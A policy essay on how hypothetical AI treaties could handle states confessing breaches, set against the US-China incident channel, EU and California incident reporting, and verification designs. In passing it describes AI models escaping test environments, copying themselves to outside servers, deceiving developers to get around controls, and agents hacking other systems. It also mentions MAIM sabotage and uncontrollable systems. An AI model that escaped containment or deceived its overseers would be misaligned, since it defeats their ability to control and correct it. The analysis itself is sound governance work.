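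Coe and Vaynman's evidence comes from three periods. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not aircraft or armies. A battleship took years to build in the open, so spies were enough to monitor the limits. Spies were worse at measuring ships, as Japan's oversized cruiser *Atago* showed, but the British Admiralty expected to notice any large excess. Limits on air forces would have required inspectors, because factories that made civilian aircraft could quickly switch to military ones. Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have exposed how few war supplies it had, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard".

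In Iraq, inspectors needed access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the office that both hid his weapons programmes and organised his personal security. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people planning a coup. Iraq therefore had reason to obstruct inspectors even after it had given up its weapons.

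The INF Treaty shows that negotiators can sometimes ease the problem. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections at any time and almost anywhere, then realised it could not accept Soviet inspectors on the same terms. The two sides later agreed on narrower inspections. At one missile factory, a sensor could show whether a departing missile was of a banned type without revealing the technical details of permitted missiles.

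The documents are good evidence that fear of exposure shaped these negotiations, but weaker evidence that it decided the results, since other things changed too. Mikhail Gorbachev came to power between the two rounds of INF talks, and he wanted agreements with Washington more than his predecessors had.

### Whether the argument fits AI

AI meets most of the conditions that make Coe and Vaynman's trade-off severe. One is that outsiders cannot see enough by themselves. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) notes that states cannot reliably learn the details of one another's computing, so satellites and spies are of limited use. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) adds that covert data centres may be hard to detect, and that developers might spread one training run across many smaller sites.

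Permitted and forbidden work can also take place on the same machines. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) applies Coe and Vaynman's argument to an imagined agreement under which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance. A cluster of chips might serve commercial customers, an intelligence agency and the armed forces, so an inspector who checked the size of one run could learn how quickly the country can mobilise its chips, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do secret work. A rival could work out how often a laboratory runs experiments even from summary figures, especially if it used AI to combine them with data on electricity use and hiring.

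Daley thinks the problem can reinforce itself. A state that fears such inferences will hand over less data, which leaves its rival less certain that the state is complying. Politicians who dislike the treaty can then use this uncertainty to demand more intrusive checks, which make the state's fear worse.

An admission about AI could help a rival improve its own capabilities, a danger that was smaller in most of Coe and Vaynman's cases. Merrin may be able to use a training method soon after learning how it works, but it cannot build a missile just because it knows where Varland keeps one. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) warns that even joint work on safety could improve a rival's capabilities or expose sensitive technology.

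A state that confesses can choose what to disclose, unlike a state under inspection. Varland could say that it had exceeded the computing limit without describing the model or the method. Merrin would surely ask for details, and might assume the worst if Varland refused, but Varland would still have more control than it would during an inspection. An admission also reveals only what the rival does not already know, so Varland would give away very little if Merrin's spies had been reading the laboratory's files for a year.

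The trade-off could ease. Harack and colleagues expect that a few years of serious work could allow states to check whether data centres follow the rules without exposing the secrets inside. Their forecast depends on technology that engineers have not yet built at scale, and even with those tools, a rival could still learn something from an admission.

### Adding exposure to the confession model

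The earlier model compared the cost of confessing with the expected cost of silence. To include exposure, let *V* be the harm a state suffers if its rival learns about its capability, and *t* the chance that the rival learns it from the report. A violator now gains by confessing when

*r* + *qS* − *h* + *tV* ≤ *p*(*F* + *S* + *V*).

*V* also appears on the right because a state that gets caught reveals its capability anyway. With the earlier values for a confidential report, Varland loses 6 if it confesses and 150 if it is caught, before counting exposure. Suppose *V* is 60. If Merrin has a seat on the committee, *t* is 1 and the losses rise to 66 and 210, so Varland should confess only if its chance of being caught is at least 0.31. If only an independent secretariat reads the report, *t* might be 0.2. The loss from confessing is then 18, and the threshold falls to 0.09.

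| Who hears the confession | No capability exposure | *V* = 60 | *V* = 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The secretariat, with a small risk that the rival learns of it (*t* = 0.2) | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| A committee that includes the rival (*t* = 1) | 0.04 | 0.31 | 0.68 |
| The public, and so the rival too (*q* = 1, *t* = 1) | 0.34 | 0.53 | 0.78 |

Secrecy from the public helps much less once capability exposure matters. When *V* is 300, keeping a confession from the public lowers the threshold only from 0.78 to 0.68, while keeping it from the rival lowers the threshold to 0.15. As *V* grows, the threshold approaches *t*. A state that mainly fears its rival will therefore confess only if the rival is at least as likely to learn the secret when the state stays silent as when it confesses.

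Existing bodies offer little protection of this kind. In the private US-Russian commissions, *t* was 1 because the only other member was the rival. Russia's commercial competitors quickly used its admission under the Montreal Protocol. An independent secretariat would do better, but the CIA penetrated the inspection teams in Iraq, which suggests that *t* would still be above zero.

The model probably overstates what a state loses by staying silent, because detection may reveal less than a confession would. A satellite image can show an undeclared building without showing how the AI models inside it work. If detection exposed only half of what a confession would, Varland's threshold with Merrin on the committee would rise from 0.31 to 0.37.

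### The threat of sabotage

*V* would be largest if exposure led to an attack. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect that if a state came close to superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks, its rivals would sabotage the project rather than let that state dominate them. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction. The attacks could escalate from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks and then to physical strikes on data centres.

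In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) most want to deter fully automated AI research, in which AI systems develop their own successors. They argue that it could let one state overwhelm the rest, or produce a system that no state could control. Varland would raise both fears if it admitted that a model had passed a dangerous threshold or escaped its operators. Admitting to an undeclared site would also tell Merrin where to strike.

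Whether the threat of sabotage encourages confession depends on how Merrin treats states that confess. Suppose sabotage would add 90 to Varland's losses. If Merrin attacks only when it discovers a hidden breach, the minimum chance of detection at which Varland should confess falls from 0.31 to 0.22. If Merrin also attacks after a confession, that minimum rises to 0.52. Merrin would struggle to make a believable promise of restraint, because a confession might give it a stronger reason to attack and a better idea of how to do it.

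Arnold doubts that rivals could see each other's progress well enough for MAIM to work. They can count chips and data centres, but the next advance may come from an algorithm that nobody outside the laboratory knows about. A state could then miss a breakthrough, or attack a harmless project such as a national cloud computing service. He also points out that spying to monitor a rival is close to spying to steal its methods. A state that fears sabotage also has good reason to spread false information that understates its progress.

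Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without their proposals. They think the threat of sabotage could push states towards inspections, which would improve visibility. *Refining MAIM*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls a similar argument circular. A state would need inspections to know when its rival had crossed the line. To get those inspections, though, it would be relying on its threat to punish the crossing. According to the essay, sabotage would also probably only delay a determined rival.

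Hendrycks and Khoja are probably right that MAIM did not create these dangers, but their reply does not answer Arnold's point about false information, which matters most for self-reporting. A treaty that relies on states to report their own progress will work badly if an honest report could get a data centre bombed.

Better defences might not make a state more willing to confess. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States deter conflict by making its AI industry more resilient. If Varland's industry were resilient, it would lose less by revealing one site. But according to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), the threat of sabotage works only if security is weak enough for states to see and disrupt each other's projects. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects became very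 resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, rivals could threaten them only with missiles. The location of a site would then matter a great deal.

### Leaders and laggards

Daley argues that a state will accept mutual warning if it expects any lead to be small and temporary. If a large lead could become permanent, warning helps the state that is behind and takes away the leader's advantage. In that case, a treaty that depends on self-reports may appeal least to the leader, even though its reports would matter most.

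Yet a leader sometimes wants its rival to know how strong it is. Coe and Vaynman note that a newly armed state has a strong incentive to prove it has the weapon, because it can then demand better terms. For such a state *V* is negative, and it would announce the achievement even if no treaty required it to. Before the weapon is ready, the state can have the opposite incentive. Coe and Vaynman cite work by David Lindsey and Branislav Slantchev showing that a state may hide its strength, even at the risk of war, to stop its opponent from preparing countermeasures. Varland might therefore conceal a dangerous model during training and announce it afterwards, when Merrin could no longer prevent its development.

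Admissions about AI are harder to believe than admissions about pollution because a state might be boasting. Nobody suspected Russia of exaggerating its CFC production to look powerful. But if Varland were behind in AI, it might falsely confess to passing a capability threshold, hoping that Merrin would treat it with more respect or pay it to give up a model it did not have. Merrin could ask to test the model, but Varland could refuse by saying the model was secret.

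People often give Iraq as an example of such a bluff, saying that Saddam Hussein kept the world guessing about his weapons to deter Iran. Coe and Vaynman cite a study by Gregory Koblentz that found no evidence for this explanation and plenty against it.

A state that is behind may also have a weakness to hide, as Britain did in the 1930s. If Varland exceeded the computing limit and still produced a mediocre model, an honest report would show that its engineers were behind. Merrin might feel safer, but it might also bargain harder.

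Theoretical models suggest that exposure can ease a race or intensify it. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, study states that can gain speed by giving up safety. These states compete less when information shows that they are far apart, and have more reason to cut corners when it shows that they are close. An admission that Varland was far ahead could therefore reduce the danger, while an admission that revealed only a slight lead could increase it.

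In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a laggard that is not very capable, or only moderately hostile, avoids a risky technology until it catches up with the leader. Admissions that reveal methods are therefore worrying, because they could help the laggard catch up. *The IAEA Solution* describes a more hopeful exchange, in which the leader shares other discoveries and the laggard gives up the dangerous technology. When the rewards for being first are high, this works only if the gap between the two is within a certain range. An admission could make such a bargain possible or ruin it by changing Merrin's estimate of the gap. All three models simplify states a great deal, and they do not show how real governments would respond to an admission about AI.

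### What silence tells a rival

A rival may still learn something from a state's silence. Senior American officials took Iraq's resistance to inspections as evidence that it was hiding weapons, although some intelligence analysts suggested that Iraq might be protecting the regime. Refusing to answer questions or open a building can look the same whether a state is hiding a weapon, a weakness or its leader's private quarters.

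Merrin should infer more from Varland's silence if states that aren't hiding a major AI breakthrough often report breaches. Suppose Merrin thinks there is a one-in-five chance that Varland is hiding one. It expects a state hiding a breakthrough to report nothing, and half of all other states to report some minor breach during the year. If Varland reports nothing all year, Merrin should raise its estimate to 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5), or one in three. If the other states never reported anything either, the estimate should stay at one in five.

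As self-reporting becomes more common, silence can therefore become more suspicious. That might push honest states to report more, but it could also lead Merrin to try to sabotage a project that does not exist. Varland could avoid suspicion by continuing to report small breaches while hiding a large one. Kaplow and Shavell's remedy is to keep investigating those who confess, but between AI rivals this would bring back the problem of what inspectors might see.

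## Reporting and naming in AI agreements, proposed and existing

No treaty limits how much computation the United States or China may use to train an AI model, so neither country can report itself for exceeding such a limit. But in September 2026, the two governments agreed to warn each other about AI incidents. The European Union and California require AI companies to report some incidents to officials, and researchers have proposed ways to verify a full treaty.

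### The US-Chinese incident channel

Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on the incident channel and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI during Xi's state visit to Washington. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the two sides had already held their first AI dialogue during trade talks that month. Each government published its own short account of the agreement, and ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The quoted passages are nearly identical, except that the White House referred to "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and promised the next exchange "by November 2026", while the Chinese State Council wrote "AI" and "in November 2026".

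In a speech on 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had worked on the channel before the summit, described the dialogue as a way to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He also expected the two sides to compare methods of testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He wanted each side to be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving its own models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Such a warning would be a confidential self-report of an accident.

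The governments left most practical questions open. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would be serious enough and what each side would tell the other. By mid-November neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, listed similar questions in Wallstreetcn's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* and also asked what should follow if a government fails to report an incident. The two sides have not yet agreed on a penalty for that.

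It is doubtful whether the November round took place. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Bessent announced the next day that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). However, the presidents' meeting was not a round of the dialogue. On 24 November, a caption in Abiri's Caixin column *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the round as set for that month, and neither government seems to have announced since then that it took place.

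The channel is for incidents, not treaty breaches. An incident need not involve a breach, since a model could escape from a laboratory that had followed every rule. A government could also breach a treaty by training a forbidden model without any accident. The United States and the Soviet Union made a similar arrangement for nuclear weapons in 1971, when they agreed to notify each other immediately of an accidental or unauthorised detonation that might start a war. Their Standing Consultative Commission later took on that agreement as well. The AI channel could likewise become part of a treaty later, but there are currently no limits for it to enforce.

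A state is more likely to send a warning if its rival would notice the accident anyway. When the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, the Soviet government told other countries nothing for two days, until workers at a Swedish power station detected the fallout. States then quickly negotiated a convention requiring early notification of nuclear accidents that could affect other countries. Other countries may likewise detect an escaped model that attacks their computers, but they will not detect one that engineers catch inside the laboratory.

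A warning could also reveal a state's AI capabilities. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former American officials argued in July 2026 that safety talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. That argument may persuade sceptics in Washington, but it gives Chinese officials a reason to say less.

### What companies have to report

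Governments can warn each other only about incidents they know of, and most advanced models belong to companies. The EU's AI Act covers developers of the most powerful general-purpose models. In 2025, the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice that fills in the details. California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives the report | The Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
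| What counts | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental rights | Death or injury from stolen or altered models or from loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; some cases of a model deceiving its developer |
| Deadline | "Without undue delay"; under the code, 2 to 15 days depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
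| Largest fine | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation |

Both laws keep much of this information from the public. EU officials must protect trade secrets and sensitive security information in the reports they receive. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law. From 2027, the emergency office is to publish an annual summary that does not identify the companies. The office may also pass reports to the federal government, after considering the risks to trade secrets and national security, and the federal government could eventually use a Californian company's confidential report to warn China.

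The European code and California's rules treat near misses differently. Suppose a model breaks out of its test environment and copies itself to an outside server, but harms nobody. The European code covers serious cybersecurity breaches, including a model copying itself out, and gives the company five days to report one. In California, loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury, but the company would still have to report the escape if the model had deceived its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Near misses are useful because they reveal a weakness before anyone dies, but they are also the easiest incidents for a company to keep to itself.

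### When an investigation follows a disclosure

OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026 that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies. The Commission would be investigating how the companies contained their models, and a regulator could not protect people if it ignored every weakness a company admitted. Even so, other developers may conclude that disclosing such incidents invites investigation.

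The effect on disclosure depends on the expected penalty for staying silent. In the earlier example, a confidential confession was worthwhile if the chance of detection was at least 0.04. If an investigation raises the penalty after a confession from 5 to 30, that threshold rises to 0.21. An extra penalty of 100 for failing to report would lower it to 0.12. An investigation therefore discourages disclosure unless the regulator punishes concealment much more harshly.

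California's maximum of $1 million is small for a company with billions in revenue. The European maximum is large enough to matter, but the AI Act sets no fixed discount for a developer that reports itself, whereas the American environmental policy that Stafford describes does. The Act's article on fines for general-purpose models does not list self-reporting as a factor, although the Commission could still consider it. For most other breaches of the Act, national authorities must consider whether the company itself notified them of the infringement when they set a fine. Under the European code, a serious incident report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which may slightly reassure a company's lawyers.

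It is too early to tell whether other companies will disclose less. OpenAI and Anthropic may have had little choice but to disclose, because the owners of a hacked system can discover the attack themselves. A better test would be whether developers keep reporting incidents that happened entirely on their own computers.

### What treaty proposals provide

Proposals for AI treaties deal mostly with how to catch violators, and much less with how a violator might report itself or when the public should learn of a breach.

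A draft treaty that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published in 2025 comes closest to a complete procedure. It would restrict the development of increasingly general AI and create an international agency to enforce the limits. Article X requires the agency to maintain secure and confidential channels, which can also be anonymous, for intelligence from member governments and evidence from whistleblowers. The treaty would protect the whistleblowers. If the information was credible, a majority of the agency's executive council could order a challenge inspection, which is a short-notice inspection of a suspected site. The host state would have to admit the inspectors within 24 hours.

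Confidentiality in Article X mainly protects people who accuse a state, which is the use Carnegie and Carson recommend. A government could presumably report itself through the same channels, but it would need an incentive. The draft might provide one if it promised a self-reporting state more time to correct the breach, or an ordinary inspection instead of a challenge inspection.

The need for a majority vote could also help a state with powerful friends block an AI inspection. Blocking an inspection is much harder under the Chemical Weapons Convention, where a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council votes to stop it. Even so, no member asked for a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, perhaps because an unsuccessful one would embarrass the accuser.

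Scher and Thiergart focus more on what inspectors could check than on institutions. They conclude that engineers have not yet built many of the ideal tools, but that greater access can often substitute for them. For example, inspectors who are allowed to walk through a data centre need fewer special chips. Granting a rival that access is risky, for the reasons Coe and Vaynman give.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, put more weight on protecting states' secrets. They identify six largely independent ways to check whether states follow rules on the use of thousands of advanced chips. One relies on security features inside the chips, two on separate devices attached to them, and three on people, including whistleblowers. A government would have to defeat several of these at once to cheat safely. Harack and colleagues also look for checks that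 work when states do not trust each other and want to protect their secrets. Both proposals depend partly on equipment that nobody has yet tested against a determined government.

Existing treaties rarely rely on one method. A comparison from Uppsala covered 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties, an average of three per treaty. An AI treaty could likewise use different procedures for different breaches.

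### Four designs for rivals

Suppose Varland has exceeded the treaty's computing limit and its rival Merrin does not know. The treaty could handle Varland's admission in at least four ways.

| Design | Who learns what | How a false report would come to light | When naming begins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports to a neutral technical secretariat only | The secretariat learns the details, and Merrin learns nothing at first | Secretariat inspections, whistleblowers and intelligence from members | When the secretariat refers an unresolved case to the members |
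| Reports to all parties | Merrin learns whatever Varland reports | Merrin compares the report with its own intelligence | Whenever any party decides to publish |
| Confidential handling with a deadline | The secretariat learns the details, and everyone learns of the breach if Varland misses the deadline | Secretariat checks before and after the promised correction | On a fixed date |
| Checks that confirm a limit | Merrin learns only whether Varland kept within the limit | The chips' records do not match Varland's declaration | After a failed check and a private chance to explain |

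#### A neutral secretariat

American pilots can report their own mistakes to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the information. The aviation regulator waives penalties for many accidental violations if the pilot reports within ten days. Pilots can trust NASA because it has no power to punish them. An AI secretariat could similarly separate the staff who receive states' self-reports from the members who decide on penalties.

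Removing names would work much less well for states than for pilots, because thousands of pilots could have made the same mistake, but only two or three governments might be able to train a particular model. If the secretariat warned members about a new method of training powerful models with little computation, Merrin would quickly guess that the method came from Varland.

Keeping self-reports secret from Merrin would encourage confession, as in the earlier model. But the secretariat would need staff whom both governments trusted, and intelligence services around the world would want its files. OPCW inspectors already protect chemical companies' secrets under detailed rules, but a method for building the most powerful AI would be a more tempting target than a method for making plastics.

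The secretariat would also need an independent way to check what Varland reports. If it only filed Varland's letters, Varland could admit to a small excess and hide a large one. Merrin could help by giving the secretariat intelligence that Varland would not see. This design works best for a breach that has stopped and puts no one in immediate danger. If a model has escaped, other governments need to know before the secretariat finishes its inquiry.

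#### Reports to all parties

The US-Chinese channel is a small version of this design, since each state can warn only its rival. It is fast and needs no new organisation. Merrin could also check Varland's report against satellite images, intercepted messages and its own spies' reports.

Merrin might see that a report was false but be unable to prove it without exposing its sources, as with the 9M729 missile. In a treaty with only two members, nobody else could decide which was right.

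Confidentiality would last only as long as both sides wanted it. Merrin could leak Varland's admission during a quarrel over trade, or use it to justify leaving the treaty. A rule against publication might help, but Merrin would lose little by breaking the rule once it had decided to withdraw. Varland should therefore assume that any report to Merrin may become public.

Some warnings are worth giving despite these drawbacks because staying silent is more dangerous. If thieves have stolen a model that can break into power stations, or one of Varland's own models is attacking Merrin's hospitals, Merrin may mistake an attack for an act of war unless Varland warns it. Varland can limit what it gives away by reporting only what the model is doing, which systems are at risk and how to block it, since Merrin does not need to know how Varland trained the model. The United States and China could agree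 on a similar short list of facts to report before an emergency happens.

#### A deadline before publication

Computer security researchers often report a flaw privately before making it public. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in software, normally gives the company responsible 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. This gives the company time to protect its users and a reason not to delay.

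A treaty body could give Varland a similar period to delete a forbidden model or bring a data centre under inspection. If Varland corrected the breach, the body would publish nothing, or would later publish a summary without names. Otherwise, it would publicly name Varland and the rule it had broken. The statement should leave out the model's design and the data centre's location, because these details would help rivals copy the model and attack the site.

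The deadline mainly discourages confessions from states that do not intend to stop. In the earlier example, the loss from exposure to Merrin is 60, and there is a one-in-five chance that Merrin learns the secret from the secretariat. If Varland is sure it can correct the breach in time, it should confess when the chance of detection is at least 0.09. A one-in-five chance of missing the deadline raises that threshold to 0.13, and certainty of missing it raises it to 0.30. These figures assume that the public statement reveals no technical secrets. A state that means to keep its forbidden model will probably stay silent, so the treaty will need other ways to detect it.

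Publication of findings should be automatic. The European torture committee names a state only after a two-thirds vote, which works reasonably well for a committee of independent members. Governments would be more likely to protect an ally or trade a vote for a favour. The World Trade Organization prevents this by adopting a panel's ruling in a trade dispute unless all its members agree to reject it. An AI treaty could publish a finding on the due date unless every party, including Merrin, agreed to wait.

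The right length is harder to settle. Three months might be reasonable for an undeclared building, but an escaped model can copy itself in minutes. The treaty would need several deadlines, and the other parties would have to learn of the most urgent breaches immediately, even if the public did not.

The main danger would be a false claim that the breach is over. Varland could delete one copy of a model and keep another on a pocket-sized memory device. Inspectors could check that its data centres were no longer running the model, but they could not prove that no copy survived. When the treaty body closes a case, it should therefore say only that Varland has completed the agreed steps.

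#### Checks that reveal only the answer

*What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed a way to check training runs without handing a model over to a rival. A model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, change as it trains. Varland's chips would occasionally save a fingerprint of those weights, a short code that changes if the weights change. Varland would later declare what the chips had been doing. Inspectors would choose a few moments at random, re-run those parts of the work, and check whether they produced the same fingerprints. If the inspectors did this inside a sealed set of computers that both sides trusted, Merrin would learn only whether the declaration was true.

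A modest number of random checks could reveal a large deception. Suppose Varland disguises a forbidden training run as work for commercial customers, so that 2 per cent of its records are false. The chance that *n* random checks find at least one false record is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, which is 0.87 for a hundred checks and 0.98 for two hundred.

Honest records would also sometimes fail the check, because chips make small errors and two machines may round numbers differently. If one honest record in 10,000 failed and inspectors checked 100 a week, Varland would face a false alarm about once every two years. Naming states after a single failed check would therefore sometimes punish innocent ones. The inspectors should first repeat the check and ask Varland privately for an explanation, as compliance committees already do with odd figures in pollution reports.

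These checks make confession less important for computing limits, because Merrin would no longer depend on Varland's honesty about declared chips. But they cover only those chips, and an undeclared data centre produces no records to sample. A model that gained a forbidden ability with less computation than expected could also pass every check on the size of its training run, so the treaty would have to require separate tests of its abilities. Those tests might themselves reveal what the model could do.

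### What Washington and Beijing could adopt now

Reporting directly to each other is the only option the United States and China have at present. They have agreed to the channel, and could decide what to report and how fast without creating an organisation or inventing new equipment. This still depends on rival agencies within each government agreeing on who may send a warning.

A neutral secretariat looks further off. At Shenzhen, Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). In September, when Trump approved the incident channel, he was also reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. The two governments could still let engineers from both countries test the sealed checks on a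 small cluster of ordinary chips with no secret work on it. The test would expose little and commit neither side to a limit.
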